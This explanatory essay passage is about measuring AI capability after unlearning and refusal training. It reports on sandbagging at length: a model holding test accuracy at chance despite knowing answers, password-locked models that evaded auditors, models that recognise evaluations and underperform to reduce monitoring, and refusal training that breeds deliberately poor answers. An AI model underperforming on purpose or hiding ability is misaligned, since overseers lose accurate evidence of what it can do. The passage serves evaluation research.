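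The leak often depends on one early token. One question asked for the price of a driving test, which the model was supposed to have forgotten. In the samples that leaked, the first digit had a probability of only 0.18, but the probabilities of the later digits were 0.64 or higher. The training had made the beginning of the answer unlikely and left much of the rest in place. (Only two samples leaked, so these averages are rough.)

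Repeated sampling also gives a model that lacks the knowledge many chances to guess. On a four-option test, a model that guessed at random each time would pick the right letter at least once in eight tries on 90% of questions. RMU's rising curve on WMDP is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. NPO's curve stayed flat at 26%, which means the model gave the same answer each time. That fits the fixed preferences that Gu and colleagues found, whereas a model that was merely unsure would vary its answers.

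### Comparison with models that never learned

The right baseline is a model that never saw the material. TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, makes such a baseline possible because its 4,000 questions are about 200 invented authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small Llama model on all 200, applied unlearning to 20 of them, and compared it with a model trained without those 20. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one answer revealed the right information.

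| Small Llama model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 200 authors | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Trained without the 20 | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

A model never trained on these authors still produced the right information for 62% of the questions within 128 tries, so some of the answers are evidently easy to guess. The same thing happened with news stories. When asked which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route, a model trained without the story produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 tries.

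NPO's leak exceeds this baseline by about 4 points for a single answer and 12 points for 128 answers. That excess could be remaining knowledge, but the other 62 points are not evidence of it.

RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, falls far below the baseline. It samples many answers from the model and trains the model against those that contain the forgotten fact. The researchers aim for a leak near zero, which is sensible for keeping private details out of a chatbot's replies. But such a low leak is evidence against erasure, because an ignorant model sometimes guesses right and this one almost never does. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since the model trained with RULE scored slightly higher than the original on the authors it was supposed to remember. The model may have learned to avoid the right answers, which requires retaining some information about them.

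The ideal score is therefore the never-trained model's score, not the lowest possible one. In this table, BLUR-NPO comes closest when the model gives 128 answers, and NPO comes closest when it gives one.

### How quickly the ability returns

A more direct check is to train the unlearned model further on a small set of related material and measure forced-answer accuracy as the training goes on. If the knowledge is still in the weights, accuracy should recover much faster than it would rise in a model learning the subject from scratch.

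The related material used for training must not contain the answers to the test questions, because a rise in accuracy may then only show that the model has learned them again. Results are most informative when training on harmless text brings back hazardous knowledge, since that text cannot have supplied it.

The comparison again needs a model that never had the knowledge. If that model needs n₀ training examples to reach a chosen accuracy and the unlearned model needs n, the saving is

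1 − n/n₀

Suppose the never-trained model needs 20,000 examples to reach 50% accuracy and the unlearned model needs 1,000. The saving is 95%, so most of what the unlearned model once knew was probably still there. A saving near zero would be good evidence of removal, though not conclusive, because a method can make a model hard to retrain without erasing anything. The evaluator should also run the same training on the control subject. If accuracy rises on that subject too, the training may only have repaired the model's ability to pick an answer letter.

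Earlier studies repeatedly recovered supposedly unlearned abilities with little further training. Pan and Wang cite these results to defend ICCU, arguing that methods that change the weights often hide knowledge too. It is still unclear whether the newer methods described here remove knowledge or hide it. Gu and colleagues did not study relearning in depth, and Easley and Farquhar say that LIRA does not stop an attacker who can train the model further.

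Filtering the training data has held up better. *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study whose harder biology test appeared earlier, trained models from scratch on data without the dangerous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training could withstand. Filtering can't help with a model that has already been trained, but if an unlearned model has really lost the ability, it should relearn it about as slowly as a filtered model does.

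## Wrong answers on purpose and tasks with no answer to force

A model under constrained decoding can't decline to answer, but it can still choose a wrong letter on purpose. Low forced-answer accuracy is evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the model is trying to answer correctly. A model that is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, can have the same attempt rate and forced-answer accuracy as one that never learned the subject.

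Hiding knowledge in this way takes very little skill. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers on a four-option test, deliberately gets a share s of those wrong, and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

K(1 − s) + (1 − K)/4 = 1/4 + K(3/4 − s)

When s is three quarters, the second term is zero and the accuracy is 25%, however much the model knows. A model can reach that value by picking letters at random, because a random letter is wrong three times out of four.

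### Scores below chance

If the model gets more than three quarters of its known answers wrong, its accuracy falls below 25%. A model needs some information about the right answers to avoid them more often than a guesser would. On 200 four-option questions, a guesser gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.1

A score of 30 is 3.3 standard deviations below the average for guessing, and a guesser would score that low about 4 times in 10,000. A model that knew 40% of the answers and always avoided them would average exactly 30, because it would get a quarter of the other 120 questions right by guessing. Clues in the options make a low score even harder to explain by ignorance, since a model that follows them should score above 25%.

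A model can still score below chance without knowing the right answers. If A is the right letter on only 30 of the 200 questions, a damaged model that always answers A will score 30. Shuffling the options removes this problem. Questions built around common misconceptions can also mislead a model that is trying to answer correctly, so the evaluator should check that the original model got most of them right. Even then, a score below chance is evidence that the model retained the information, not that it aims to deceive the evaluator, because unlearning can train a model to avoid right answers without giving it that aim.

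The test's bigger weakness is that it misses any model whose target is 25% or higher. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that did much better than chance and still hid part of its ability. One team trained five models, and another team had to find the sandbaggers among them. One of the two sandbaggers, called Cedar, imitated a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase and found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

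The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly in that phase and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. The first team had trained odd habits into some of the harmless models, such as overusing double negatives. Classifiers of internal activity did better than transcripts at picking out Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the investigators had caught a sandbagger that sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. Cedar made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, so there were no such clues.

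### Missing easy questions and passing hard ones

A model can have an ordinary total score but an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers. Evaluators can check the pattern with item response theory, which gives the probability of success as σ(a(θ − b)). They estimate each question's difficulty b and steepness a from the answers of many models, estimate the suspect model's ability θ, and then calculate how probable its answers are.

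Suppose a model of a certain ability should pass an easy question with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.2. The probability that it passes only the easy one is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The probability that it passes only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The score is one out of two in both cases, but the second pattern is 36 times less likely. Over a whole test, evaluators add up

x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

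for every question, where P is the predicted probability of success and x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They subtract the expected total and divide by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result marks an improbable pattern.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. The "right" answer on these benchmarks is usually the safe one, such as refusing a harmful request, so θ, the trait the theory estimates for each model, is a kind of safety rather than knowledge.

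Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that only looked harmful. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01), so a single average safety score would mix separate traits. The number of factors is less certain, because one of the statistical checks supported only two.

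To test their check for sandbagging, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The instruction applied to every question, only to questions about the type of harm on which the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold so that the check flagged 10% of the ordinary models.

| When the model was overcautious | Flagged by its answer pattern |
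|---|---|
| On its weakest type of harm | 28 of 31 runs (90%) |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 runs (97%) |
| On every question | 11 of 31 runs (35%) |

The first two rows pool three wordings of the instruction, whose separate rates ranged from 80% to 100%. Each rate comes from only 10 or 11 runs, so the lowest, 8 out of 10, is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. False alarms would be common in practice. If 5 of 100 models were selectively overcautious, the check would flag about 5 of them and about 10 honest ones.

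A model that is cautious on every question looks like an ordinary model with a different θ, so the pattern check missed most of those runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a second check that compares the model's θ on a 40-question retest with an earlier estimate for the same model. This check caught 84% of the runs in the last row. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of the runs in each group. A model is flagged if it fails either check, so the combined false-alarm rate must be at least 10%.

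These rates do not show that the checks can find hidden ability. The questions reward refusal, so caution raised the models' scores, and the checks detected extra refusals. A sandbagger on a knowledge test instead gives wrong answers to questions it could get right. The researchers also warn that models instructed to misbehave may be easier to catch than models trained to do so, and that their results do not cover a model trained to evade the checks. Cedar's training illustrates the problem, since a model that successfully imitates a weaker one should produce the weaker model's pattern of answers.

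If unlearning erases what a model knew about viruses, the model will fail easy virus questions and still pass hard questions on other subjects. Its θ will also fall below the earlier estimate. Both checks could flag this model even though it is answering as well as it can, so neither can tell erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

The estimates may also be unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test takers and far more questions than human exams. They compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The more scalable ones could give inaccurate rankings and estimates for individual questions when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

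Their warning applies to the safety study, although their paper came out a month before it. The safety study assumes normally distributed abilities, and 36 of its 192 models come from one company, Alibaba. The study's researchers also ran into the problem of small samples. They chose the 25 questions that best separated strong from weak models in one half of their sample and tried them on the other half. On HarmBench, the benchmark used for the sandbagging test, these questions kept only 38% of their estimated power to separate models. The figure rose to 76% after the researchers added assumptions that rule out extreme estimates.

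The false-alarm rate is more reliable because the researchers based the threshold on the scores of real models. It could still be wrong for a new model that differs from those in the sample.

### Further training on correct answers

Further training can reveal hidden ability that no question brings out, just as it can show whether a model kept knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. If training on only ten correct answers sharply raises a model's score on other questions, the model probably had the ability already. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls such training the most widely adopted approach to recovering hidden capability.

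To test how well training recovers hidden ability, researchers need models with a known amount of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. The researchers then measured how much of it further training could recover without the password.

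On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter is less informative than a whole answer and easier to memorise. An evaluator who trains a model on ten answers from WMDP, which is also multiple-choice, and sees no improvement has therefore learned very little about whether the model is hiding ability. Demonstrations that were often wrong, or that the model could not imitate well, recovered less of the hidden ability however many there were.

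Taylor and colleagues obtained similar results with their sandbaggers. One correct demonstration of a task restored Cedar's full performance on it. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and its score on those rose by about 35 percentage points after a single demonstration. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain did not come from hidden ability.

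Harmless models improved too. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and an unaltered Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The researchers made such gains more likely by testing each model at several stages of training and keeping the stage with the largest improvement. A gain is evidence of hidden ability only if it is much larger than the gain of a comparable honest model after the same training. Without that comparison, the training is more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, as the researchers also conclude.

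The demonstrations also have to match the task on which the model underperforms. Training Cedar on one task raised its scores on most of the others, because it underperformed on almost every task. Oak did not improve on the cybersecurity challenges when the researchers trained it on other tasks, and the investigators wrongly classified it as harmless. An evaluator who suspects a model of deliberately underperforming on questions about viruses can't rule that out by training it on school mathematics.

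Correct demonstrations may not exist when a model is more capable than the people or models checking it. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a study from the 2026 ICML conference, tested a weaker model as the supervisor. The sandbagging models gave wrong answers to problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. The researchers trained them first on the supervisor's answers, then with reinforcement learning, using the supervisor's judgments as the reward.

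The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that the two steps together recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance, even with the very weak Llama-3.1-8B as supervisor. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. Ordinary training with ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%.

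The method worked much less well when the model could tell training from deployment. With the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Such a model can answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and then go back to underperforming. Its evaluation score would stay low after training, which would look like inability.

Real models may be able to make this distinction. Kumari's September 2026 news article, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, summarises the discussion of sandbagging in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. According to the article, Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and it thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers believe. Models could also lower their performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, either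 on human instructions or by their own choice. They might choose to do so because a low score could improve their chances of release or reduce monitoring.

Anthropic presents sandbagging on these tests as a possibility and does not claim to have caught its models doing it. Kumari adds that the company is making its tests more realistic but also wants safety arguments that do not depend on testing, such as arguments based on monitoring after release.

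The experiments with trained sandbaggers may make the method look better than it is. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without being trained to. They also trained both sandbaggers from the same Llama model. A large gain after a little training is therefore good evidence of hidden ability if honest models gain much less, but the lack of a gain is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

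### Long tasks

A long task such as writing a program or planning a laboratory experiment has no short answer to force. A mask can make the model fill in every field of a plan but can't ensure that the plan is any good. The evaluator also can't list the permitted answers and compare their probabilities, because many different plans could work.

Refusals also add up over a long task. If a model has a probability r of refusing at each step, it gets through n steps without refusing with probability

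(1 − r)ⁿ

For r = 2% and n = 50, this is 36%. A model that rarely refuses a single request may therefore fail to finish most long tasks. A willing model that makes a fatal mistake in 2% of steps would have the same completion rate. A reader can tell these two models apart from their transcripts, because only the first one refuses. But the transcripts can't be used to distinguish the second model from a sandbagger that makes the same errors deliberately. The Decoder gives the example of a model that reads the wrong data file during a research task, which it could do by mistake or on purpose.

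Some steps of a task have short answers, such as which of four functions contains a bug. An evaluator can turn these steps into questions and force the model to answer them. Wrong answers would help locate the missing ability, but right answers would not show that the model could do the whole task, which also requires choosing the steps and recovering from mistakes.

Training on demonstrations is also harder here. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody may be able to produce a good example answer for an open-ended task like research. Their experiments used only tasks with clear right answers. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it needs a reliable judgment of the result. A model may also fail because it lacks suitable tools or runs on poor agent software. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that further training does not show how much better a model would do with good tools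 and software.

### Versions trained without refusals

Since developers can't force an answer to a long task, they test a version of the model trained not to refuse. This version should attempt nearly everything, so its score should be closer to the model's ability. This method isolates the effect of refusal less well than switching off an outside filter, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the training changes the model itself.

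Suppose the ordinary version of a model refuses 60 of 100 hazardous tasks and completes 20 of the others, while a version trained not to refuse completes 45. The difference of 25 is a fair estimate of how many more tasks the ordinary version could complete if it didn't refuse, but only if the training changed the model's willingness and not its ability. The figure of 45 would be too high if training on correct answers to hazardous requests taught the model something new, and too low if the training damaged the model. The developer can check for damage with harmless control tasks.

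Taylor and colleagues saw such damage when they trained their models to give helpful answers to harmful requests. The refusal rate fell almost to zero, but scores on most other tests also fell. So a very low refusal rate is not enough to show that a version without refusals performs at its full ability.

The comparison also assumes that a model tries to succeed once it stops refusing. The same training did not improve either sandbagger's performance, because neither was underperforming by refusing. Earlier studies did recover hidden ability this way, but Taylor and colleagues say those studies often used training material much closer to the tests. They also warn that training against explicit refusals could produce sandbagging. If the training penalises only replies like "I can't help with that", a model may learn to give a poor answer instead. Its attempt rate would rise to nearly 100% while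 its accuracy stayed low, which would look like a lack of ability.

A developer can check for this by training the version without refusals a little more on correct demonstrations of the task, where they exist. A large improvement would mean that the first score was too low, whether because of sandbagging, damage or poor prompting.

### Partial compliance

Even counting attempts is hard on long tasks, because a model can comply with only part of a request. It may start work and then refuse, as Fable 5.1 often did on LatchBio's biology tasks. It may also finish the task but leave out a part it treats as dangerous, with or without noting the omission.

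Suppose a model is given 100 tasks. It refuses 30 immediately and refuses another 20 after starting them. It submits 15 results with a required part missing and 35 complete ones, of which 28 work. The overall score is 28% under any rule for counting attempts, but the other two measures depend heavily on the rule.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempt rate | Accuracy on attempted tasks |
|---|---|---|
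| Any work on the task | 70% | 40% |
| Any submitted result | 50% | 56% |
| Only a complete result | 35% | 80% |

The middle rule is closest to the definition used for short questions, but it groups the 15 incomplete results with the ordinary failures. Reporting all four groups separately avoids this and lets readers apply a different rule. For abandoned tasks, the evaluator can also report how many steps the model completed correctly, which is a lower bound on what it can do.

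Incomplete results are the hardest to interpret. If the answer includes a note that something was left out for safety reasons, the evaluator can record a partial refusal. If there is no explanation, the evaluator can try the same task on the version without refusals. If that version supplies the missing parts and they work, the gaps were probably refusals. If it leaves out the same parts, the model may be unable to produce them or may be hiding that it can.
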